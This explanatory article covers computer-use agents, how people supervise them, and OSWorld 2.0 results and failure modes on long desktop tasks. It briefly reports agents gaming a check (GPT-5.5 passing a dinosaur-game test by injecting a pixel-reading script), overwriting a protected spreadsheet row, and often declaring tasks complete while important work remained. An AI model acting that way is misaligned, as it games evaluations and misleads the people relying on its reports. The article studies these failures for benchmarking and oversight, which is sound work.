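# Long-running computer-use agents: success on desktop tasks and the cost of interrupting people less often

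## What is a computer-use agent, and how can a person supervise one?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, and often its command line. Someone gives it an instruction in ordinary language, such as a request to book a campsite or file an expense claim, and the agent opens programs, reads what they display, and clicks and types to carry it out. Because it works through the same interface people use, it needs no special connection to each program and can use old company portals as well as modern web shops. It can also do much of the damage a person could do at the same keyboard, such as emailing the wrong client or deleting a folder, so somebody has to decide how closely to watch it.

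### The observe-and-act loop

The actions come from a large language model, which has no direct connection to the machine. A second program, the harness, passes messages between the two. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes this exchange. The harness sends the model the user's instruction and a list of available actions. The model often begins by requesting a screenshot, which the harness takes and sends back. The model uses the image to work out which button or field comes next, then replies with an action in a fixed format, such as a left click 512 pixels across and 742 pixels down. The harness performs the action and returns the result, usually with a new screenshot. The loop continues until the model replies without requesting an action, which the harness treats as the end of the task, or until it reaches the developer's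 limit on the number of rounds. Each round is called a step, and the complete record of observations and actions is called a trajectory.

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the same loop as perception, reasoning and action. The agent reasons in a running text, using both past and current screenshots and actions.

Every action passes through the harness, so ordinary software can hold an action for a person to approve or reject, even when the model would have gone ahead. The agent sees the screen as a series of screenshots, and the screen can change before it acts. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 108 long desktop workflows, of which the best agent tested finished about a fifth. It describes a hotel-booking site with a drifting pop-up advertisement. The agent finds the close button in the screenshot, but the button has moved by the time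 it clicks. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking the result, and suggests that developers instruct it to take a screenshot and evaluate the outcome after each step.

### Commands, code and batched actions

Few agents rely on the mouse alone. Anthropic offers 17 screen actions, from clicking and dragging to zooming in on small print, and notes that Claude typically uses a command line and a text editor alongside them. Developers using OpenAI's models can instead let the model write and run short scripts, which OpenAI considers a better fit for work with loops and conditions, according to its guide *Computer use*. Models differ a good deal in how much they use each approach. Yuan and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, file operations and direct calls to software, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 devoted roughly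 37% to these methods, roughly 37% to screen actions and the rest to neither.

A person can watch an agent fill in a form by following the pointer, but a script can rewrite a dozen files while nothing moves on the screen. To check the script, the person has to read code.

Batching, where the model returns several actions at once, also makes an agent harder to follow. In OpenAI's preview version, the model returned one action at a time. In the current version it can return several together, as it can in Anthropic's. A typical batch clicks on a search box, types a phrase and takes a screenshot. The harness runs the actions in order. Under Anthropic's rules, it stops at the first failure and reports the remaining actions as not executed, so that the model can plan again.

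When Yuan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 with one action per step, it averaged 190.5 steps per task. With batching, which allows several actions per step, it averaged 103 steps but made 481.8 tool calls (individual clicks, typed strings and commands). A supervisor who checked once per step would therefore check less often while the agent did more. Anthropic advises developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to make that check before each action in the batch, since a single batch can complete a whole operation.

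### From public betas to desktop products

Anthropic opened computer use to developers on 22 October 2024. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (Anthropic, 2024) described Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the first frontier model to offer computer use in public beta, and acknowledged that the feature was "at times cumbersome and error-prone". OpenAI released a consumer product, Operator, on 23 January 2025. *Introducing Operator* (OpenAI, 2025) presented it as an agent with its own remote browser, available at first to Pro subscribers in the United States. On 17 July 2025 OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT under the name ChatGPT agent.

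The products of 2026 moved onto the user's own machine. Anthropic launched Cowork on 12 January (Willison, *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, 2026). Cowork works inside a folder that the user gives it access to. One of Anthropic's examples is making an expense report from a folder of receipt photos (Ars Technica, *Anthropic launches Cowork, a Claude Code-like for general computing*, 2026). The first version ran on Macs. The Windows version followed on 10 February (Anthropic, *Cowork*, 2026).

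Anthropic introduced screen control for Claude on 23 March, in *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026), Claude first tries connected applications such as Slack and the calendar, and takes over the pointer only when it has no other means of access. The user grants permission for each application, as VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude can now control your Mac* reports, and can text instructions from a phone while Claude works on the desktop.

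In about seventeen months, the agent went from being a developers' experiment to running on the computer that holds the user's files, and the user no longer had to be in the room. Several of the 2025 safeguards had depended on someone watching the screen.

### An expense claim in 493 steps

One task from *OSWorld 2.0* serves as an example throughout. A researcher who attended the AI conference NeurIPS 2025 and gave a talk at Stanford wants the registration fee, flights and accommodation reimbursed. The agent must follow the reimbursement policy, find the receipts in an email inbox, check them against a bank account, fill in the expense form, attach supporting documents and submit the form. The inbox, bank and expense system are working replicas, so no real money moves.

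Yuan and colleagues published the key moments of one run. By step 9, the agent has scrolled to the part of the policy that lists account codes, such as 10120 for conference airfare. At step 102, it opens a receipt for four nights' lodging. The receipt lists a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes before the total of $2,353.99, so the agent could mistake one of the other amounts for the total. At step 139, it opens an earlier expense report to find the researcher's employee number and cost centre, which appear nowhere else. It filters the bank record for travel charges at step 249 and runs a script that assembles three documents of evidence at step 274. It spends most of the remaining steps filling in forms, and submits the claim at step 492.

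The run earned 0.76 of the available credit. The agent submitted the claim, but with discrepancies in the location for the daily allowance and a few images missing from the attachments.

The task also has two complications that careful reading at the start would not reveal. An email arrives while the agent is working and changes what the claim should contain. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that the agent has to raise with the user. Another language model plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts.

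### Forms of supervision

The researcher can first control this run by approving or correcting a list of what the agent intends to do. This takes one reading, but it happens before the new email arrives and before anyone has spotted the inconsistency. The researcher can also give permission in advance, as part of the instruction. OpenAI lets an agent upload files without asking again if the user's original request explicitly allowed it, and the researcher did ask for attachments to be uploaded with the claim.

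In a confirmation request, the agent or its harness pauses and asks the user to approve a specific action before it happens. OpenAI's guide says an agent should always ask immediately before submitting anything to a third party on the user's behalf, so an agent that followed it would stop at step 492 even though the researcher had written "submit the claim". OpenAI trained the model behind Operator to ask before placing orders and sending emails, but this safeguard works only when the model recognises that it is about to take such an action. A check in the harness doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but the harness may receive only a click at a pair of coordinates, and software must then work out that the click would land on the Submit button.

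People easily confuse confirmation requests with clarification questions because the agent stops and waits after both. In a clarification question, the agent asks the user for information rather than consent. In another *OSWorld 2.0* task, a visa-document application, one agent found that a financial certificate covered $12,000 of an $18,000 programme cost and asked for a corrected certificate. The user's approval alone would not have resolved the shortfall. The inconsistency in the expense claim also requires information from the user.

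The person, rather than the agent, starts an interruption. For example, the researcher sees the agent copying the service fee instead of the total and stops it. Somebody has to be watching for this to work, which is why OpenAI gave Operator a "watch mode" that required close supervision on email and financial sites. A person can go further by taking over and doing the step by hand. Operator asked users to do this for passwords and payment details, and collected no screenshots while they typed. OpenAI's current guide still reserves a few actions for the person, including the last step of changing a password and bypassing a browser's security warning.

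A human checkpoint is a planned pause when a person inspects the work so far before the agent continues. In the expense claim, a good place for one would be just after step 274, when the evidence documents exist and the form is still empty. The researcher could compare the documents with the receipts and notice a missing image. When the agent asks for confirmation at step 492, the whole claim is filled in, with five expense lines and three attachments, and a user who is asked only whether to submit may not open any of them.

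Finally, a person can review the finished result. This may be enough for a spreadsheet or a draft, because a wrong figure in a draft harms nobody until someone uses it. But by the time the researcher reads the expense claim, the expense system has issued a report number and the claim has gone to an approver, so the researcher can find errors only after they have been submitted.

### Three measures of a long task

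"Long" has at least three meanings in this field. Task length is the time a skilled person would need to do the task. Running time is how long the agent takes. The number of steps is how many times the agent repeats the loop.

The number of steps an agent takes is not proportional to the time a person needs for the same task. The original benchmark, *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), collected 369 mostly short desktop tasks, and Yuan and colleagues later measured the median human time at roughly two minutes. For the tasks of *OSWorld 2.0*, released on 26 June 2026, the median is about 1.6 hours, some 48 times as long. Yet the agents' steps rose only about tenfold, from around 30 per task to 318 for Claude Opus 4.7 working one action at a time. Batching actions reduces the same model's count to about 161 steps on the same tasks, which still take a person just as long.

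Running time depends on things unrelated to how hard the work is, or nearly so, such as the speed of the model and the websites. In the benchmark's standard set-up, the harness waits three seconds after every action. If the expense claim task used that setting, its 493 steps included nearly 25 minutes of waiting, not counting the model's computing time. A single step can also take a long time if the agent starts a slow script or waits for a download.

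Task length indicates how much work the user hands over. Running time indicates how long the agent may run unattended, and how much can change in the inbox while it does. The number of steps, or better, the number of tool calls inside them, is a rough count of the points where something can go wrong or the agent could ask a person. An agent that worked for eight hours did not necessarily do a job that would have taken a person eight hours.

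More frequent checks give the user more chances to catch mistakes, but they also interrupt the work more. The work stops while the agent waits for an answer, and the user has to leave something else to read the request and remember what the task was about. In a run with hundreds of actions, asking about each one would use up much of the time that delegation was meant to save. A person who approves one request after another may also stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. If the agent seldom asks, the user gets uninterrupted hours, but a wrong total from step 102 can end up in the form and the attachments before anyone sees it, and the agent can send an email or a payment that nobody can take back. The number and placement of checks a run needs depend on how often agents make such errors and how often people catch them.

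## How often do agents finish desktop tasks?

Agents now finish most desktop tasks that would take a person a couple of minutes, but fewer than half of those that would take an hour or two. The result for short tasks is fairly reliable. The result for long tasks is less certain because scores rose quickly during 2026 and developers measured them in many different ways. One leaderboard lists completion rates of both 31% and 44% for the same model.

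### Two-minute tasks

In *OSWorld*, the benchmark behind most short-task scores, an agent works in a real operating system on tasks such as moving files, changing a program's settings or looking something up. A script then checks the machine to see whether the agent reached the goal. When the benchmark appeared in 2024, people completed about 72% of its 369 tasks and the best agent completed about 12%.

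Some failures were caused by problems with the benchmark, *OSWorld*, rather than by the agent. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that created it, spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before the release, but later collected about 300 reported issues. In July 2025 the group published a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified. *OSWorld*'s rules also let testers leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, so a score can cover either 361 or 369 tasks.

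Scores then roughly doubled in a year. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 at 43.9% in July 2025, Sonnet 4.5 at 62.9% in October 2025, Sonnet 4.6 at 72.1% in March 2026 and Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026. *OSWorld 2.0* cites 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, and a June table by R&D World (2026) shows developers' own scores ranging from 78.7% to 85.4%. The top official entry, at 90.2%, is a framework from Intelligence Indeed that lets the agent act through code as well as the mouse and keyboard.

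gentic.news, a site that tracks agents, puts the human score at 72.4% and counts about ten models above it. The human figure dates from before the repairs, though. People in 2024 faced some broken tasks that agents in 2026 did not, so the agents' lead is probably smaller than it looks.

Scores also depend on how many steps the tester allows. Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the tasks within 15 steps, 58.1% within 50 and 62.9% within 100. Most entries in Yutori's copy come from a single run, so a gap of one or two percentage points is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

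### What the short tasks leave out

Yuan and colleagues, who include members of the original team, argue in *OSWorld 2.0* that high scores on the old benchmark overstate progress. The old tasks support their argument. They are short and involve an average of only 1.35 applications or services, and most consist of one self-contained action or a short series of them. An agent can do well without having to remember information for hundreds of steps.

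A two-minute task also leaves little to supervise. The user can watch the whole run, or do the job by hand if it goes wrong, with about as much effort as it took to write the instruction. Deciding when to check an agent's work is harder when the job is long enough that the user would rather not watch.

### A benchmark of longer workflows

OSWorld 2.0's tasks are of that kind, and 69.6% of them take a person more than an hour. They range from visa forms and purchase orders to rebuilding a machine part from an engineering drawing. In one, the agent has to black out every spider in a 19-second video game clip because the user is afraid of them.

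The human times are less precise than the median of 1.6 hours suggests. Each task's time combines the midpoints of two ranges, such as 10 to 30 minutes, given independently by two annotators. Two annotators also completed every task from start to finish during quality control. This shows that the tasks are feasible, but it is not a pass rate and isn't comparable to the 72% on the old benchmark.

Agents work on a real desktop, but the websites they use are 31 replicas of services such as Gmail, Slack and Booking.com. Yuan and colleagues built replicas because live sites change their layout and block automated visitors. An agent on the open web has to cope with both, which is a reason to expect somewhat worse results there. In other respects the benchmark is closer to office work than its predecessor. In ten tasks, emails or chat messages arrive midway and change what the agent should do, and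 in six the agent should ask the simulated user a question before continuing. No one corrects the agent unprompted, so the scores are for unattended runs.

At the end of each task, software runs an average of 27.25 scoring checks on the state of the machine. A check might compare an amount in a form with the correct one, or look for a file the agent should have uploaded. A language model judges what a simple program cannot, such as whether an email suits its context. Those judgements make up 11.53% of the total score, and the model chosen as judge agreed with human annotators on 98.5% of the checks it assessed.

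### The authors' own runs

Yuan and colleagues ran the agents themselves on all 108 tasks in the benchmark's first release (v2026.06.24), allowing up to 500 steps per task. Each model ran at its highest reasoning effort, except for one that ran without extended reasoning. Binary completion is the share of tasks in which every check passed. The partial score is the average credit per task.

| Agent | Actions per step | Binary completion | Partial score | Cost per task | Tool calls per task |
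|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | several | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.4 | 481.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | one | 18.5% | 49.3% | $76.1 | 190.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | several | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.6 | 597.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | one | 13.9% | 49.1% | $35.8 | 318.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | several | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.5 | 149.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | one | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.3 | 253.3 |
| MiniMax M3 | one | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.4 | 326.7 |

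The best agent finished about 22 of 108 tasks. Because the user also pays for failed runs, the cost per finished task is much higher than the cost per attempted task. Each finished task costs about $350 with Opus 4.8 using batched actions, $196 with GPT-5.5, and $185 with Opus 4.7 using batched actions. MiniMax M3, the cheapest model in the table, costs about $52 per finished task but finishes only one task in twenty.

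Longer runs did not always help much. Snorkel AI, a data company that worked with the benchmark's authors, publishes an *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard with scores at 150, 300 and 500 steps. GPT-5.5 completed 13% of the tasks at all three limits. Opus 4.7, taking one action at a time, completed 4.6% at 150 steps and 13.0% at 300. At 500 steps, it finished only one more task, though its partial score rose from 39.8% to 49.1%.

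With only 108 tasks, chance also affects the results. If we treat the tasks as a random sample of similar work, a measured rate of 20.6% is compatible with a true rate of about 13% to 28%. Comparing two agents on the same tasks is somewhat more precise, but the difference between 18.2% and 20.6% is still only two or three tasks.

### How an agent can earn 76% and fail

The expense claim illustrates what the partial score includes. The agent submitted the claim and earned 0.76 of the credit. If the task had 27 equally weighted checks, that score would mean six or seven failed, but the weights vary.

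The faults are in the daily allowance and the supporting images, which an accounts office uses to decide whether and how much to pay. A careful approver would send the claim back, but a less careful one might pay the wrong allowance. Binary scoring gives the run a zero, the same score as an agent that never opened the inbox.

The spider video is an even clearer example of the problem. Opus 4.7 delivered a clip with the right number of frames, but it left a spider visible in one of the places the check sampled and blacked out some of the background. Removing most of the spiders doesn't come close to success for a user who is afraid of them.

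Finished tasks earn full credit, so if *b* is the binary completion rate and *s* is the average partial score, agents earn an average credit of (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*) on the tasks they don't finish. For Opus 4.8 this is (0.548 − 0.206) / 0.794, or 43%, which means a typical failed task in June 2026 was a little under half done.

Binary completion also has weaknesses. In the visa-document task, Opus 4.7 obtained the corrected certificate, checked it and submitted the application. It still lost credit because, according to Yuan and colleagues, the scoring software mishandled the format of an answer. They found possible mismatches between the real and recorded outcomes in 46 of GPT-5.5's 108 runs and 43 of Opus 4.7's. This loose category also includes expired sessions and unexpected resets, and a run's inclusion doesn't mean that the agent had finished the job. Agents can also pass a task without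 showing the skill it was meant to measure. GPT-5.5 passed a test of timing based on Chrome's dinosaur game by injecting a script that read the screen's pixels and pressed the keys.

Even so, binary completion is closer than partial credit to what a user who walks away needs to know. When an agent finishes only part of a task, somebody has to find what is missing, and the agent has usually not pointed it out.

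### Results since the launch

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch post for the model of that name, reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This is a partial score, so the matching June figure is 54.8%, not 20.6%. OpenAI also used a later release of the benchmark, v2026.08.08, ran only the tasks that work without internet access, and reported the best result at any level of reasoning effort. The benchmark's developers warn that changes to tasks, websites or code can shift scores, and that only results from the same release should be compared.

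OpenAI's launch table doesn't include a binary completion rate for Astra, and the partial score gives only a rough idea of it. Three other agents with partial scores within half a point of 73% have binary completion rates of 28%, 33% and 36%. If Astra is like them, it finishes about a third of the tasks.

Several organisations have published scores for Claude Opus 5, so it best shows how much the testing method matters. The table below lists these scores with other recent results. Some of Anthropic's figures come from Vellum, a software company that reproduced Anthropic's launch table. Details of several other scores, including Meta's and Google's, come from Steel.dev, a site that records how each developer obtained its score.

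| Model | Who ran it | Binary | Partial | Release and tasks | Step budget | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel | 31.4% | 68.3% | release not stated | 500 | Snorkel's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard |
| Claude Opus 5 | benchmark's authors | not given | 70.2% | August, offline subset | not stated | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | not given | 70.6% | release not stated | 500 | Steel.dev |
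| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 39.6% | 75.4% | August, modified tasks and grading | not stated | Vellum |
| Claude Opus 5 | not stated | 44.3% | 77.7% | release not stated | 500 | Snorkel's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% | August, modified tasks and grading | 500 | Vellum |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | not given | 72.6% | August, offline subset | not stated | OpenAI |
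| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | not given | 65.7% | August, offline subset | not stated | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel | 27.3% | 62.7% | release not stated | 500 | Snorkel's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | not given | 69.2% | August, offline subset | 500 | Steel.dev |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% | August | not stated | Steel.dev |

The partial scores for Opus 5 differ by more than nine points and its completion rates by thirteen. These differences are larger than most gaps between competing models, so a ranking based on this table would be of very little use.

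Some of the spread comes from changes to the tests. Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for the results it published with Fable 5.1, and the older Fable 5's score rose from 66.1% to 72.9%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 lists computer use among the areas with the largest gains, but the gain in the launch table is modest. Fable 5.1 finished 41.7% of tasks, compared with 36.1% for Fable 5 and 39.6% for Opus 5. Much of the apparent jump from June's 20.6% comes from models released in between, and some of it may come from the changed test.

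Developers also summarise their runs differently. According to Steel.dev, Anthropic's 70.6% for Opus 5 is an average of five runs, whereas Google reported the best of three for Gemini. A best-of-three score tends to be higher than an average, even if the two models are equally good.

The highest completion rate, 44.3%, is the hardest to interpret. It is one of two entries for Opus 5 at maximum effort on Snorkel's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, which doesn't explain why they differ. The exact figure, 44.33%, doesn't match any whole number of tasks out of 108 but does match 43 out of 97, so the run may have left some tasks out. Opus 5 also finished more tasks at its "high" setting (36.9%) than at the next setting up (33.3%), which suggests that chance has a considerable effect on each of these numbers.

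Most of the scores come from organisations with a stake in them. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) noted in September that the benchmark's official list had not changed since 25 June, so the later results come mainly from the companies that sell the models and from Snorkel, which helped develop the benchmark. Snorkel's lower figure for Opus 5, a leading model of mid-2026, is a little under a third. It is probably the safest single estimate, since Snorkel does not sell the model and Steel.dev identifies the run as Snorkel's own. Anthropic's figures put the best model at about two fifths. On either estimate, completion has risen well above the 20.6% of June, but agents still get something wrong or leave something out in most hour-long jobs.

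By the formula above, Fable 5.1 also earned more partial credit on the tasks it did not finish, averaging 62% compared with 43% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's modifications may account for part of this difference. If the trend is real, it makes checking harder in one respect, because a user can see at a glance that half of a form is empty but has to read closely to find one wrong figure in a form that looks complete.

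### Running time and cost

From latency simulations on OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI estimates that Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol roughly 75. Astra also scored higher, so it did not save time by giving up early. The median task takes a person about 96 minutes. This suggests that the fastest agents now need less than half as long as a skilled person, though the comparison is loose because the agents' times are simulated and cover only the offline tasks.

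The time an agent saves depends on its speed, how often it succeeds, and how quickly the user can find its mistakes. Astra's user would get a result after 40 minutes, but if the estimate of a third is right, two out of three results would need more work. A user who has to reopen every receipt to check an expense claim repeats much of the job.

Costs seem to be falling faster than completion is rising. According to Steel.dev, Simular, which builds agents and helped create the benchmark, reports that its Sai agent reached a partial score of 73.0% and finished 28.25% of the tasks, at $15.70 per task attempted. That is about $56 per finished task, compared with about $350 for Opus 4.8 in June. Nobody outside Simular appears to have repeated the test.

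### Other tests of long office work

Other benchmarks from 2026 support the general picture, but their completion rates vary widely. Agents' Last Exam sets professional tasks whose results software can verify. It tests screen control less than OSWorld 2.0 does, since only 34% of its public tasks name a graphical program as the main tool, and agents may do the rest through commands and code. OpenAI reports scores of 59.3% for Astra, 55.5% for Opus 5 and 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the same order as in its OSWorld 2.0 results.

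The scores are higher than the binary completion rates on OSWorld 2.0, but they also depend on the version of the test. On version 1.1, Snorkel's site ranks a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, first at only 46.9%. The average also covers tasks of very different difficulty. Machine Heart's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE's Hardest Tier* reports that Fable 5 passed none of the hardest tasks while it led another ranking of agents.

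MyPCBench tests whether an agent can navigate one person's files, accounts and history. Its tasks are shorter than those in OSWorld 2.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 45.8 steps per task on MyPCBench, according to Yuan and colleagues, and 253.3 on OSWorld 2.0.

The lowest scores come from MBABench 2.0, in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets across 101 expert-written tasks. Snorkel's site lists Astra first, with a pass rate of 15.8% when it runs in Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers, and 7.9% when it runs in ChatGPT. To learn how often an agent will finish its own spreadsheets, a company would have to test the whole product it plans to use on its own work.

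## Why does success fall as tasks get longer?

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake that nobody corrects. This explains some of the decline in success, but a formula based on this alone fits the desktop results poorly. Tasks of equal length vary widely in how hard they are for an agent, and some causes of failure have little to do with length.

### Compounding over many steps

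Suppose a task takes *n* steps, the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the run. The agent then finishes the task with probability *p*ⁿ.

The result is very sensitive to small differences in *p*. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged close to 300 steps per run on OSWorld 2.0 when it took one action at a time. Over 300 steps, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes about 5% of runs, while one that gets 99.9% right finishes about 74%. To finish half of its runs, an agent must make no more than one mistake in about 430 steps, and to finish 99% of them, no more than one in about 30,000.

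A user would struggle to tell these agents apart by watching them. If the researcher with the expense claim watched the first 30 steps, the 99% agent would complete them without a mistake in about three runs out of four. Over all 493 steps, that agent would finish fewer than 1% of such claims, while the 99.9% agent would finish about 61%.

### A constant failure rate

Steps are an awkward unit of task length because an agent can batch several actions into one. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord instead measured tasks by how long a person needs to do them. He assumed that an agent that has not yet failed faces the same risk of failing in every minute of work. Statisticians call this risk the hazard rate. If it is constant, success declines exponentially with task length, and each agent has a half-life *h*, the task length at which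 it succeeds half the time. For a task of length *t*, the success rate is 2^(−*t*/*h*).

Setting this expression equal to 0.8 gives *t* = 0.32*h*. An agent that finishes half of the tasks that take a person an hour would therefore finish 80% of those that take 19 minutes. It would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

Ord argues for the constant rate by treating a task as a series of obstacles, any of which could end the attempt. Longer tasks contain more obstacles, which don't need to be equally long or equally hard. The constant rate fitted the data reasonably well. Those data came from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. However, Kwa and colleagues found that the task length agents completed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the length they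 completed half the time. A constant rate implies a factor of about three, so the agents were less dependable on short tasks than their half-lives would suggest.

### Desktop results by task length

Yuan and colleagues sorted the 108 desktop tasks into five groups by how long they take a person. The table below gives binary completion for two of their agents, followed by two calculated columns.

| Human time | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Constant rate | Two kinds of task |
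|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 45 minutes | 25 | 20.0% | 24.0% | 22% | 23% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 3% | 18% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0.3% | 15% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 0.05% | 13% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | almost 0% | 7% |

The constant-rate column starts from 22% at 30 minutes, the two agents' average on the shortest tasks, and applies the same failure rate per minute up to the midpoint of each longer group. This implies a half-life of just under 14 minutes and a success rate of about 0.05% for the group with a midpoint of 150 minutes. Each agent finished one task in that group, a success rate about a hundred times the prediction. The prediction was also too low for the 24 tasks between 90 and 137 minutes. At 0.3%, neither agent should have finished any of them, but each finished four.

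The groups are so small that one task changes a rate by four to six percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished two tasks in the 90-to-137-minute group and two in the next group, which had fewer tasks, so its rate rose slightly. The zeros for the longest tasks also don't rule out a true completion rate above zero. An agent with a true rate of 16% would still fail all 17 tasks about one time in twenty.

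Differences between tasks could explain why success falls so slowly at first. For example, the agent might have a half-life of 150 minutes on a quarter of desktop tasks, which suit it, and only five minutes on the rest. Nearly all the successes, even on short tasks, would then come from the suitable quarter, and the decline after that would be gradual. The last column of the table shows the result. These numbers could be chosen freely, so the close match is no evidence for this particular split. The example does show that a constant failure rate on each task can produce a slow overall decline if the rate differs between tasks.

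### Falling risk or unequal tasks?

In another explanation, the risk of failure falls as a run goes on. An agent that has survived the first hour may have understood the task and be less likely to fail in the second. Ord came to accept this view after Gus Hamilton, another analyst, fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. This curve has an extra parameter, *k*, which equals 1 when the failure rate is constant and is lower when the rate falls over time. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, which Ord published in February 2026, reports values of *k* clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, compared with about 0.37 for people.

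A lower *k* makes success on very long tasks more likely than the half-life formula implies, but success on short ones less likely. This difference matters most to a user who wants near-certainty. Hamilton found that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but the Weibull estimate of the task length that an agent completes 99% of the time is a twentieth of METR's. Ord concluded that nobody knows which estimate is right.

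Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a preprint from November, that the data don't establish a falling failure rate. Zhao proves that a curve like METR's can come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate, if the rates differ between tasks, and even from tasks on which the risk rises as the agent works. Running the same tasks again could settle the question, but measuring the curve more precisely would not.

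If the risk of failure per hour is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task of the same kind, since both require getting through two hours at the same risk. If agents succeed twice at the short task more often than once at the long one, the risk on a task can't be constant or falling on average. Zhao found this pattern for five leading models in an older release of METR's data. In the newer release, whether the pattern appeared depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

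The test also requires assumptions that Zhao could not check, including that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Apparent rises in risk may only mean that the time a task takes a human is a loose measure of its difficulty for an agent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of results, supports this interpretation. On software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

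If desktop tasks behave the same way, an agent that fails to complete an expense claim will often fail again if it starts over. An earlier success on a similar claim would also be better evidence that the agent can do the job than the claim's length.

### Repairing mistakes, and making new ones

Under the formula *p*ⁿ, a single mistake fails the run, but in practice an agent can notice a wrong click and go back. If it repairs a share *r* of its mistakes, the chance of an unrepaired mistake at each step falls to (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). An agent that gets 99% of its steps right and repairs half of its mistakes finishes about 22% of 300-step runs, compared with 5% if it repairs none. If it repairs nine out of ten, it finishes 74%, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes and repairs none. These figures ignore the extra steps that repairs take.

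Agents put little effort into repairs. Yuan and colleagues divided the runs into five-step stretches and had GPT-5.5 label the activity in each, and people verified the labels. Recovery and repair together took less than 7% of every agent's effort. Claude Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair. By comparison, agents spent 15.5% of their effort working out what was on the screen and 9.8% on verification.

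The agents probably made more than a few mistakes, despite the small share of repairs. In 90 of GPT-5.5's 108 runs and 86 of Opus 4.7's, the agent stopped or declared the task complete while important work remained or without checking enough. Lack of steps or time substantially limited only one GPT-5.5 run and 26 of Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.5 usually stopped on its own, which helps explain why it finished the same share of tasks with 150 steps as with 500.

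In 98 runs, Opus 4.7 responded to setbacks by repeatedly retrying or checking, but it didn't learn enough about what had gone wrong to get further.

One mistake can also cause others. An agent that copies the wrong total from a lodging receipt might later treat the correct bank charge as the discrepancy. When any mistake ruins the run, these further errors do not lower the completion rate, but they make repair harder the longer the agent waits, because there are more errors to correct. Yuan and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. Measuring it would require experiments that score each step separately, as Zhao recommends for studying how risk changes during a task.

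### Five ways in which long runs fail

Yuan and colleagues describe five recurring problems that cause agents to fail, some of which depend more on task length than others. They found that agents seldom fail because they cannot click or write code.

Agents lose information they had or miss information they could have had. In one purchasing task, the agent plays an accountant who fills in order forms according to a manager's rules. While it works through the requests, the manager allows an exception for a camera, then raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and names a different approved vendor. The agent has to notice each message and work out which finished rows are now wrong. Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed a late approval for Salesforce software. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row.

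However, agents can still complete a task when messages arrive midway. Both agents completed three of the ten tasks with such changes, a higher rate than across the whole benchmark. Their partial scores on these tasks were slightly below average, and ten tasks are too few for a firm conclusion.

The agent fails on the hotel site with the drifting advertisement because the screen changes between its screenshot and its click. Three consecutive screenshots show the advertisement in the upper right, the lower left and the middle right, and the agent notes that it keeps coming back. Thinking harder doesn't help, and may make things worse by lengthening the delay. A person would finish this booking quickly, so the difficulty has little to do with the length of the task.

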